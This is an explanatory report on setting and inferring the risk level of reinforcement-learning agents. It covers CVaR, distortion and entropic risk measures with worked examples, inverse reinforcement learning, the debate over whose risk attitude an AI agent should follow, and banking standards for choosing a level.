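# Setting the Risk Level of a Learning Agent and Inferring Risk Attitudes from Human Behaviour

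## What is a risk level, and how does it change a decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. At every step the agent is in some state (for a delivery robot, its location and battery charge), takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state, usually with some chance involved. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, or episode. Many systems discount later rewards using a discount factor γ a little below 1, which makes the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return.

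As Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, an agent that maximizes its average return is indifferent between a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. A firm close to bankruptcy is not indifferent between the two. Godbout and Durand (2025) give a medical example in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, where software that looks for the shortest path to an organ for surgery should avoid a path that runs too close to an artery. A risk-sensitive agent judges an action by the spread of its possible returns as well as their average, and a number or function in its design sets how much weight the bad returns get. The best known of these numbers is the risk level α of a measure called CVaR.

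Somebody has to choose a machine's risk level, and it is not obvious who should or on what grounds. People make risky decisions every day, so a machine might be able to learn the level by watching them, if their behaviour reveals it at all. This report covers how to set the risk level and how to infer it from behaviour, and both questions need some definitions first.

### From a distribution to a number

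A policy produces different returns in different episodes because of chance, so we treat the return as a random variable X. We can describe its distribution, called the return distribution, by its quantiles. The quantile F⁻¹(u) is the value that the return falls at or below with probability u. The mean is the unweighted average of all the quantiles from u = 0 to u = 1.

Suppose an agent must choose between 10 for certain and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The gamble's mean is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. Whether a more cautious agent should take it depends on how it combines the two possible results into one number.

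Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

At α = 1 the "worst fraction" is everything and CVaR is the mean. Smaller α means more caution, and as α approaches 0 only the worst possible result counts. For the gamble, any α up to 0.1 takes in nothing except the loss, so CVaR is −40. Above 0.1 the worst fraction contains the whole loss plus a slice of the wins of size α − 0.1, which gives

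CVaR_α = [0.1 × (−40) + (α − 0.1) × 20] / α = 20 − 6/α

The sure 10 has a CVaR of 10 at every α.

| Risk level α | CVaR of the gamble | Weight on the loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | 1 | sure 10 |
| 0.25 | −4 | 0.4 | sure 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.2 | sure 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.167 | indifferent |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.125 | gamble |
| 1 | 14 | 0.1 | gamble |

The choice changes only at α = 0.6, so a designer deciding between 0.2 and 0.3 would get the same result with either value, while moving from 0.58 to 0.62 would reverse it.

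Value at risk (VaR), a simpler measure than CVaR, is the α-quantile itself. At α = 0.25 the gamble's VaR is 20, and it would still be 20 if the loss were −4,000. CVaR depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability, which is a large part of its appeal. A popular shortcut computes CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but Godbout and Durand state it only for continuous distributions. For this discrete gamble at α = 0.5, the quantile is 20 and every outcome is at or below 20, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 14, while the correct value is 8.

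A learning agent rarely knows the distribution, so it has to estimate the tail. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes a quantile level u as an extra input and outputs the matching return for each action. To act on the mean, the agent draws values of u uniformly from the range 0 to 1 (32 of them in their experiments), averages the outputs for each action and picks the action with the highest average. To act on CVaR, it follows the same steps but draws u from the range 0 to α. Rawat trains such a network once over the full range and changes only the range at decision time, which adjusts the risk level without retraining. A series of such choices may not give the best CVaR over a whole episode, because applying a risk measure at each step can differ from applying it once to the total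 return.

### Reweighting probabilities

CVaR is one member of a larger family. Take a function g that rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and average the quantiles with the slope of g as the weight:

ρ_g(X) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) g′(u) du

This g is a distortion function. With g(u) = u, every quantile has equal weight and the result is the mean. With g(u) = min(u/α, 1), the slope is 1/α up to α and zero after it, so the result is CVaR. A concave g is steepest near u = 0, so it puts extra weight on the low quantiles and makes the agent risk-averse, while a convex g makes it risk-seeking.

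In the example, the loss fills the quantiles from 0 to 0.1, so its weight is g(0.1) and the gamble is worth 20 − 60 g(0.1). Only the value of g at 0.1 affects the choice. Any agent of this family refuses the gamble if that value is above 1/6 and accepts it if it is below. One alternative that Dabney and colleagues tested, the Wang distortion, shifts every probability by a fixed amount λ on the scale of the normal distribution, giving g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A positive λ makes the agent risk-averse, and in the example the agent switches from accepting to refusing when λ rises above about 0.31.

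So a Wang agent and a CVaR agent can agree on this gamble, but they treat good outcomes differently. CVaR gives no weight to quantiles above α. An agent with α = 0.1 would refuse the gamble even if the win were 20 million, since the worst tenth of outcomes would still be −40. The Wang distortion gives every outcome at least a little weight. Mixing CVaR with the mean, as κ E[X] + (1 − κ) CVaR_α(X) with κ between 0 and 1, also gives weight to good outcomes. With α = 0.1, the agent accepts the original gamble only if κ is at least about 0.93. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, extend the same idea to weighted averages of CVaR over many levels, so describing an agent's caution takes a whole curve rather than a single α.

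### Reweighting amounts

Economists more often transform the payoffs and leave the probabilities unchanged. A utility function U measures how much each return X is worth to the agent, and the agent maximises the average utility E[U(X)]. If U is concave, each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the agent is risk-averse. A convex U makes the agent risk-seeking, and a linear U makes it risk-neutral.

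The exponential utility U(x) = (1/β)(1 − exp(−βx)) leads to the other measure that reinforcement learning uses heavily. To compare a gamble with a sure amount, one asks which sure amount has the same utility as the gamble has on average. For the exponential function the answer is the entropic risk:

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), as in this report, a positive β is risk-averse, a negative β is risk-seeking, and the measure approaches the mean as β goes to 0. The example gamble is worth 12.1 at β = 0.01, 9.6 at 0.02, −1.4 at 0.05 and −17.2 at 0.1. The choice flips at a β of about 0.018, where the gamble's value falls below 10. At β = −0.01, the gamble is worth 15.4, which is more than its mean.

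For small β, the entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. It therefore resembles the older mean-variance criterion, which subtracts κ times the variance from the mean. The gamble's variance is 324, and under mean-variance the choice flips at κ of about 0.012. The two criteria differ more as β grows. A rare large loss raises the exponential average faster than it raises the variance, and mean-variance also penalises better-than-expected outcomes.

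β and α are different kinds of quantity. α is a pure fraction, and β depends on the units of reward. Double all the payoffs, so that the choice is between a sure 20 and a gamble on 40 or −80. Under CVaR nothing changes and the flip stays at α = 0.6. Under entropic risk the flip moves to half its old value, about 0.009, so an agent with β = 0.01 accepts the gamble at the original stakes and refuses it at double stakes. Some people do behave like this, so it need not be a defect, but an engineer who rescales the rewards to make training more stable also changes the agent's caution, perhaps without noticing. No general table converts β into α, because the match depends on the gamble.

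Both measures fit one template, the optimised certainty equivalent, which is the largest value of b + E[f(X − b)] over all b. The agent treats an amount b as certain and applies a function f to the difference between the outcome and b. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists the mean, CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance as cases. For entropic risk, f is the exponential utility above. For CVaR, f(x) is x/α when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so shortfalls below b are multiplied by 1/α and surpluses are ignored. With α = 0.5, the best b for the gamble is 20. A win then leaves no surplus and a loss leaves a shortfall of 60, which counts double, so the value is 20 − 0.1 × 2 × 60 = 8, as before.

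### CVaR as a worst case

A risk level can also express distrust of the stated probabilities. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ, provided that no factor exceeds 1/α and the new probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can reach:

CVaR_α(X) = min E[ξX], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

At α = 0.5 the cap is 2, so the adversary doubles the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 0.2. This leaves 0.8 for the win, and the mean becomes 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. The third column of the table above lists these altered probabilities. In this choice, an agent with α = 0.5 behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent who believes the loss is twice as likely as stated. Godbout and Durand call 1/α a perturbation budget. It is smallest at α = 1, where the adversary cannot change the probabilities, and grows as α falls.

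This definition may be the most useful for someone who has to pick a number, because an engineer can at least begin to estimate by what factor the probability of a disaster might be wrong. The set of probability distributions the adversary can choose from is called the risk envelope. According to *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), every coherent risk measure has a risk envelope, and the measure's value is the worst mean over that set. Distortion measures with a concave g are coherent, as *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) notes, but VaR is not. Entropic risk is not coherent either, because it does not generally double when all payoffs double, as a coherent measure must.

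The adversary can only multiply the probabilities in the agent's model, so even a very small α offers no protection against a disaster to which the model assigns zero probability. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes risk-averse methods, which deal with aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains however much one learns, from robust methods, which deal with epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how the world works. Robust methods guard against a chosen set of alternative models. CVaR uses the mathematics of robustness, but its alternatives are only reweightings of outcomes that the agent's model already contains.

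### A warning about notation

The direction of α varies between papers. Dabney and colleagues, like Godbout and Durand, use the convention followed here, in which a small α is cautious. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use the reverse, so α = 0 is neutral and their estimator averages the worst 1 − α of the sampled returns. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise writes the CVaR distortion as min(x/(1 − α), 1). In Dabney and colleagues, "CVaR at 0.1" is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which is −40 for the example gamble, so the agent refuses it. In Singh and colleagues, it is the average of the worst nine tenths, which is 13.3, so the agent accepts.

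Smaller differences in convention can also cause confusion. Rawat's "CVaR95" refers to the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which is α = 0.05 in this report. Ashlag and colleagues call the CVaR level β, a letter also used for entropic risk. Cheng and colleagues work with losses, so their worst outcomes are in the upper tail. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that a risk measure in the strict sense is minimised, that agents rank options by its negative, and that the literature uses the same name for both. The safest way to check a paper's convention is to find the setting at which its measure equals the mean, then see which direction makes the agent more cautious.

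### Reading the level off behaviour

So far, the risk level was set first and the choice followed from it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring what a person was trying to achieve from demonstrations, which are records of the situations the person was in and the actions they took. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and describe a closely related method in econometrics with a longer history. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

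Cheng and colleagues observe that most IRL studies assume people maximise expected reward, often for simplicity. This amounts to fixing α = 1 before looking at any data, which can distort a study's findings. If a person takes the sure 10, a risk-neutral model can explain the choice only if the loss feels worse to them than −80, twice its face value. If the person instead takes the payoffs at face value and judges by CVaR, the same choice shows that their α is below 0.6.

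Identifiability means that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. It fails here, because offering the same choice a million times would still show only that α < 0.6. The rewards, utilities or risk measures consistent with the data form the feasible set, and narrowing it requires a different question. If the same person is offered a sure 5 instead of the sure 10 and now prefers the gamble, α must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, assuming CVaR is the right kind of measure. But an entropic agent with β between about 0.018 and 0.034 would have given the same two answers.

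## Whose attitude to risk should a machine follow?

Even if we could measure someone's risk level exactly, we would still have to decide whether a machine should act on it. The passenger in a self-driving car, for example, may be in a hurry and willing to accept some danger, while the company that built the car may have to pay for a crash. A pedestrian who never agreed to the risk could be killed, and a road regulator has to consider every car on the market. All four have some claim to set the car's α, and they may well want different values.

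In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine the claims that users and developers have over an AI agent's attitude to risk. The agents they consider carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In one example, Nate and Kate each value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no bookings and offers a 50 per cent chance of a table, while a table at the mediocre one is certain. Nate chooses the fashionable restaurant and Kate chooses the mediocre one. A booking assistant given only their tastes and the odds would send both to the same restaurant, against the wishes of one of them.

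### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of what such an assistant is for. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results. Its developer sets the tool's attitude to risk, or at least keeps it within bounds, and users choose among finished products.

Retirement funds already work like off-the-shelf tools. The brokerage Charles Schwab compared three model portfolios over the period from 1970 to 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and to $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Customers choose how much risk to accept, but only within a range that experts consider reasonable, and none of the three portfolios consists entirely of stocks.

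The choice between the models depends partly on why a risk attitude matters to the person who has it. It may be a strategy for getting other things, such as money, or it may matter in itself, because a cautious person dislikes having risks taken on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's savings on an extremely risky bet and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost something despite the profit only if caution matters to them in itself and not just as a strategy. But the example relies heavily on the bet paying off, since even a client who cares only about money had good reason to object beforehand.

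Copying the user is also hard because a person can have conflicting attitudes to risk. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment may also dread a poor retirement, which those safe choices make more likely. The developer of a proxy has to decide which attitude to copy and also has to measure them, which is difficult because different ways of eliciting risk attitudes often give different results.

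Many designs fall between the two models. A developer can copy the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, or start from a default and shift it part of the way towards the user's attitude. The developer can also vary the setting by subject, so that an assistant takes more chances with restaurants than with savings.

### What the developer owes

Developers also have a duty of care. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case behind the modern law of negligence, established that people must take reasonable care to avoid injuries they can foresee. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this duty to risk settings by distinguishing recklessness from negligence. A driver who knows the brakes are bad is reckless, while one who never had them checked is negligent. Similarly, a developer who releases a setting that tests have shown to be dangerous is reckless, while one who never tests how an agent behaves at different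 risk levels is negligent. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing track records, which for a travel assistant would include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. They give no general threshold for recklessness because it depends on the stakes and the context.

The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that a developer who doesn't know the user's attitude to risk choose the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak considers losses but ignores missed gains, which already assumes a strong form of risk aversion.

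The gamble from the previous section, which pays 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, supports their objection. It is worth a sure 14 to a risk-neutral user and −4 to a user with α = 0.25. If the alternative is a sure 10, the neutral user loses 4 when the machine wrongly refuses the gamble, and the cautious user loses 14 when it wrongly accepts, so Buchak's rule looks right in this case. But if the alternative is a sure 5, the loss is 9 either way, and if the alternative is a sure 0, the neutral user loses 14 and the cautious user only 4. So the size of the harm can't justify a general default to caution. Buchak's rule needs a moral reason for treating losses differently from missed gains, and the seatbelt example has one, because the loss is a bodily injury.

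Someone who never chose the risk can also be held responsible for it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to federal investigators, would probably have prevented the crash. The replacement system delayed hard braking by one second to rule out a false alarm. This delay was in effect a risk setting that Uber chose. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants users to share responsibility must explain the settings to them and give them enough time to intervene.

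An agent's effects on other people further complicate the proxy model. A car that copies its passenger's extreme aversion to being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the limit, so accurately copying one person's caution can be reckless towards everyone else. Agents can also make it harder for people to be cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves 20 miles an hour above the limit and careful drivers have to keep up. If many agents in a market take more risk than people do, cautious people may have to take more risk too or lose out.

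### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that users and developers can reasonably want different risk settings even when they agree about values and probabilities. An artificial agent decides in place of some human, and Thoma calls the question of which human the moral proxy problem. That human could be a low-level agent, such as the driver or rescue coordinator who used to face the decision, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many machines at once.

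Her argument starts from standard engineering practice. Designers write an objective function that scores outcomes, then build the machine to maximise the expected score. The machine is therefore risk-neutral about the score.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows for caution through a concave utility function. Thoma's talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents* gives the example of a person whose utility is the square root of the money received. This person prefers a sure £100 (utility 10) to a 50 per cent chance of £300 (expected utility 8.66), even though the gamble averages £150. But if utility measures how much something is really worth, this explains the person's caution only if each extra pound is worth less than the one before. The same explanation doesn't work for lives, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Thoma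 calls caution beyond what this declining value explains "pure" risk aversion, and the standard design rules it out.

People show this kind of caution, and it does not seem irrational or immoral. Thoma imagines a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected number of people saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2, so a risk-neutral machine always chooses Accident 2, and would still do so if the chance of saving three fell to 34 per cent. Many human coordinators would choose Accident 1. Thoma argues that a machine standing in for such a coordinator should be able to make the same choice.

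A designer, however, decides for many rescue centres at once, and at that scale insisting on the safe option looks unreasonable. Over 100 independent cases, the cautious policy saves exactly 100 people and the risk-neutral policy saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the risk-neutral policy saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5 per cent, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04 per cent.

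In her second example, a self-driving car has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person at the roadside if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill 300 people on average. Changing would kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250.

Both preferences are reasonable, since the coordinator faces one choice and the designer faces a hundred. The designer's decision doesn't change the odds in any single case, so it offers a cautious coordinator no benefit that could persuade them to accept it. Thoma concludes that designers must decide whose problem the machine is solving before choosing its attitude to risk.

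Both answers have drawbacks. If machines follow individual users, the total result will almost certainly be worse. If they follow designers or regulators, users have to live with choices they would not have made, and a few institutions gain control over decisions that many people used to make separately. Thoma also thinks the problem weakens the popular view that designers and users share responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases. In a shorter essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma accepts that the right answer may vary with context.

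### One bet refused, a hundred accepted

A single person can also have both of these preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one flip but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 a flip, and the chance of losing money overall on a hundred flips is only about 7 per cent.

The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that this combination can be inconsistent with expected utility theory. Suppose someone would refuse a single flip at any level of wealth they could reach during the series. After 99 flips they would refuse the last one, so they should prefer 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. To be consistent, they must either accept the single flip or refuse the hundred, but the theory doesn't determine which preference to change. A developer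 who wants to correct the user's attitude therefore needs some other basis for choosing between them.

The economist Matthew Rabin found a similar conflict between small and large stakes in 2000. Suppose a person maximises the expected utility of total wealth, has a concave utility function U, and at every wealth level w refuses a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110. The refusal means that the gain adds no more utility than the loss removes:

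U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100)

Because U is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the marginal utility (the value of one more dollar) at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the marginal utility at w − 100. Marginal utility therefore falls by at least one eleventh for every $210 of extra wealth. It falls by at least 61 per cent if the person becomes $2,100 richer, and by more than 99.99 per cent if they become $21,000 richer. Further gains then add almost no utility, and Rabin showed that this person must refuse a coin flip that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, however large.

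Few people are that cautious. The result does not require the person to refuse the $100 flip at every wealth level. If they refuse it at all levels between $100 and $300,000, then at $290,000 they must also refuse to risk $2,000 for an even chance of $12 million. An investment assistant that fitted such a utility function to its owner's small bets would turn down almost every large opportunity.

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) cites a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that Rabin's result affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income, where U applies to the gain or loss itself. CVaR also avoids the result. If the rest of a person's wealth is certain, an agent with α = 0.95 accepts a coin flip whenever the gain is at least 1.11 times the loss, whether the loss is $100 or $10,000. But at α = 0.5 or below, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains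 only the loss, so the agent refuses to risk one dollar for an even chance of winning a million.

### When repetition justifies near-neutrality

Repetition can also change which bets an agent accepts under CVaR. An agent offered one flip of the coin that wins $1,000 or loses $750 accepts only if α is at least 0.875. If it applies CVaR to the total of 100 independent flips, it accepts at any α above about 0.19. A fairly cautious agent can therefore act almost risk-neutrally towards each flip, as long as it judges the series as a whole.

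This reasoning also applies to users who face many similar choices. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that even under Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which puts extra weight on worse outcomes, people who judge whole courses of action should choose nearly as they would under expected utility theory. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect automation to have a similar effect, because owners have less reason to be cautious about each trade when an agent makes many more trades than they could. The disagreement between user and designer may mostly disappear for small, frequent decisions, but it remains for rare, serious ones, such as those in a rescue or a crash, which a designer sees thousands of times and a user perhaps once.

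The number of repetitions needed to make the risky option almost certain to do better depends on the gamble. If the risky option is better by d on average and the difference between the options has standard deviation s, the chance that it does worse over N independent cases is roughly Φ(−√N × d/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the rescue case with a 50 per cent chance, d/s is 1/3, and 100 cases give near-certainty. With a 34 per cent chance, d is only 0.02 and s is about 1.42. The risk-neutral policy would then save fewer than 100 people in about 46 per cent of runs of 100 cases. A designer of a few hundred rescue centres could not claim that the policy was almost certain to do better, because 99 per cent confidence would take around 27,000 cases.

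Independence matters even more. If one hidden flaw makes all the coin flips land the same way, 100 flips are equivalent to one flip with stakes a hundred times larger, and the agent again needs an α of at least 0.875. When each pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the spread of the average never falls below that of 1/ρ independent cases. With ρ = 0.1, a million cars give no more protection than ten independent ones. Thoma explicitly assumes independence, but copies of one program share the same software and its flaws. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often correlated, and mention flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency traders. A designer who controls the whole fleet therefore has the strongest reason to consider its total outcome, but is also the most exposed to a common failure.

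Agents also commonly fail by using a wrong probability. Suppose heads comes up 40 per cent of the time, but every copy of the agent assumes 50. Each flip then loses $50 on average. The agents have about a 70 per cent chance of losing money overall after 100 flips and a 97 per cent chance after 1,000, so repetition makes a loss more likely. Thoma considers only agents that can assign precise probabilities, but a learning agent usually has only estimates, and being nearly risk-neutral is safe only if those estimates are good.

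The argument also assumes that gains and losses add rather than compound. Suppose each round of an investment multiplies a user's savings by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so a risk-neutral agent invests everything every time. After 100 rounds, the average result is about 131 times the original savings, but the median is about half a per cent of that original amount, and the user ends up poorer with a probability of about 86 per cent. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) proves that, with growth of this kind over a long horizon, the best choice for an expected-utility maximiser generally depends on extremely unlikely outcomes, and someone who bets on extraordinary wealth will almost surely be disappointed. Repetition is therefore a poor reason to make an agent risk-neutral when it manages one person's savings.

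### The people who bear the risk

So far only the user and the designer have chosen the attitude to risk, but in the rescue and driving cases other people die, and their attitude may differ from both. Suppose four people know that one of them will be at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, but not who will be where. If the centre always goes to Accident 1, each has a 25 per cent chance of rescue. If it always goes to Accident 2, each has a 37.5 per cent chance, because each has a 75 per cent chance of being there and a 50 per cent chance of being rescued if so. Each of them either lives or dies, so even a very cautious person should want the higher chance. None of the four shares the coordinator's wish to be sure of saving somebody.

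This is a better argument for neutrality than the one from repetition, since it works for a single rescue and does not need independence, but it does require people to be equally likely to end up in each position. In the lane-changing case, a neutral policy moves danger from people at the roadside to people in other cars. This helps someone who walks everywhere but may harm someone who drives all day, so fewer total deaths does not show that everyone would have agreed to it. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Neither a user's consent nor a warning in the car's manual can meet this condition for a pedestrian.

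A company has a weak claim to decide on the pedestrian's behalf. It sees the total over many cases, as Thoma's high-level agent does, but its total may include legal costs and sales as well as injuries. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies could make decisions that millions of people used to make, without the democratic checks that apply to a president who takes too many risks. A regulator can at least answer to the people exposed. Thoma's strongest reason for leaving the choice to users is that a state should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. This reason is most convincing when only the user bears the losses. An investment assistant could therefore offer its owner a wide range of risk levels for their own savings, but a car should not let its passenger decide how much danger pedestrians face.

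## How can a designer arrive at a number?

Whoever sets an agent's risk level must choose a number, but few people have an intuitive sense of what α = 0.3 means. A designer can take the number from a standard, derive it from a limit on losses or from doubts about the model, pick it after comparing trained agents, or leave it to the operator. These methods start from different information, so they can give different numbers for the same decision.

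### Borrowing a number from a standard

The best-known official risk level comes from banking. Banks must hold capital to absorb trading losses, and the Basel Committee, an international forum of banking supervisors, sets the minimum. Its rule used to rely on value at risk at 99 per cent, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the committee agreed to replace this with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent. Expected shortfall is the finance industry's name for CVaR, so the new level is α = 0.025.

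The supervisors changed the measure because value at risk does not reflect the size of losses beyond its threshold. They chose 97.5 per cent, which leaves a tail of 0.025, because it captures a broadly similar amount of risk to the old 99 per cent, while the results are generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. For normally distributed losses, the old measure gives 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the new one 2.34. With fatter tails the new rule is stricter. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the figures are 4.54 and 5.04.

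The rule also contains more than α. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks start from losses over 10 days and scale them up to horizons as long as 120 days for assets that are hard to sell. They must also calibrate the measure to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. A designer who copies only the α of 0.025 and applies it to data from quiet years can end up less cautious than one who applies an α of 0.1 to data from a crisis.

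The number also has a different purpose in banking, where it determines how much capital a bank must hold but leaves the bank free to pursue profit. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.025, by contrast, refuses every gamble with at least a 2.5 per cent chance of ending below the sure alternative, which few designers would want in a delivery robot.

AI has no equivalent number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. One part of it, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk tolerance as the readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, and explicitly does not prescribe a level. Laws, system owners, industries, communities and policymakers can influence the tolerance. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's guidelines where these exist and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where they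 don't. An organisation's governing authorities can determine the policies that direct its risk tolerance. NIST also warns that the developer of a system and the organisation that deploys it may use different risk metrics, so a company that buys an agent "set to 0.1" should ask what the 0.1 measures.

### Stating a limit on losses

Many people find it easier to describe an outcome they couldn't accept than to choose a risk level. A delivery company might say that its robot may damage the goods on at most one trip in a thousand. The designer can turn this into a constraint and let the agent maximise its average return within it:

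maximise E[X] subject to P(X < c) ≤ δ

Here c is the return below which an episode counts as a failure, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The designer does not have to choose an α.

In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, a designer might count any negative return as a failure. If δ = 0.05, the gamble fails too often and the agent takes the sure 10. If δ = 0.15, both options are acceptable and the agent takes the gamble, which has the higher mean. Using δ as the value of α can reverse this choice. At α = 0.15, the gamble's CVaR is 20 − 6/0.15 = −20, so an agent maximising CVaR takes the sure 10.

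A limit on the probability of failure ignores how bad the failures are. If the loss were −70 instead of −40, the gamble's mean would be 11, still above the sure 10, and the agent with δ = 0.15 would still accept. A loss budget can prevent this. Suppose the designer requires the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, which is the CVaR at α = 0.25, to be at least −5. The original gamble passes with −4, and the version with the larger loss fails with −16. An agent with this budget takes the original gamble for its higher mean, whereas an agent that maximises CVaR at the same α takes the sure 10.

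A constraint also implies an extra penalty for each failure, which the designer can inspect. Suppose the agent may choose between the options at random. With δ = 0.05, its best policy is to gamble half the time, which gives a mean of 12. Each extra percentage point of permitted failure would raise the mean by 0.4, so at the margin the constraint adds a penalty of 40 to each failure, and the loss of 40 counts as 80. Constrained learning algorithms often search for this penalty, the Lagrange multiplier, by raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it when the agent fails less often than the limit allows. If the penalty turns out absurdly high or low, the designer has a reason to reconsider the limit.

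Strict limits are hard to verify. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand episodes takes about 3,000 test episodes without a failure. Banks face the same difficulty with the risk that borrowers default, which they must measure at the 99.9 per cent level over one year. The Basel Committee acknowledges that standard backtesting, which compares forecasts with actual losses, cannot directly validate a model at this level, so banks must rely more on stress tests and scenario analyses. The designer also has to say whether the limit applies to each trip or to a series of trips, because a robot that fails on one trip in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent trips.

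### Allowing for error in the model

A designer can also choose α using the worst-case reading of CVaR, in which probabilities may be wrong by a factor of up to 1/α. If the model may understate the probability of a bad outcome by a factor of up to k, the designer can set α = 1/k. The example gamble is then worth 20 − 6k, so the agent accepts it when k = 1.5 (a value of 11) and refuses it when k = 2 (a value of 8).

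Test data can help estimate k. Suppose the gamble has lost 10 times in 100 trials. The estimated probability of loss is 10 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval reaches up to about 17.6 per cent. This gives k = 1.76 and α = 0.57, so the agent takes the sure 10. After 100 losses in 1,000 trials, the interval reaches only about 12 per cent, α rises to 0.83, and the agent accepts the gamble. The interval covers only sampling error, so if the simulator is wrong or conditions change after testing, the designer has to set k by judgement.

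A limit on failures and an allowance for error can lead the same designer to opposite choices:

| What the designer believes | Choice | Matching risk level |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of episodes may end in a loss | sure 10 | any α below 0.6 |
| At most 15% of episodes may end in a loss | gamble | any α above 0.6 |
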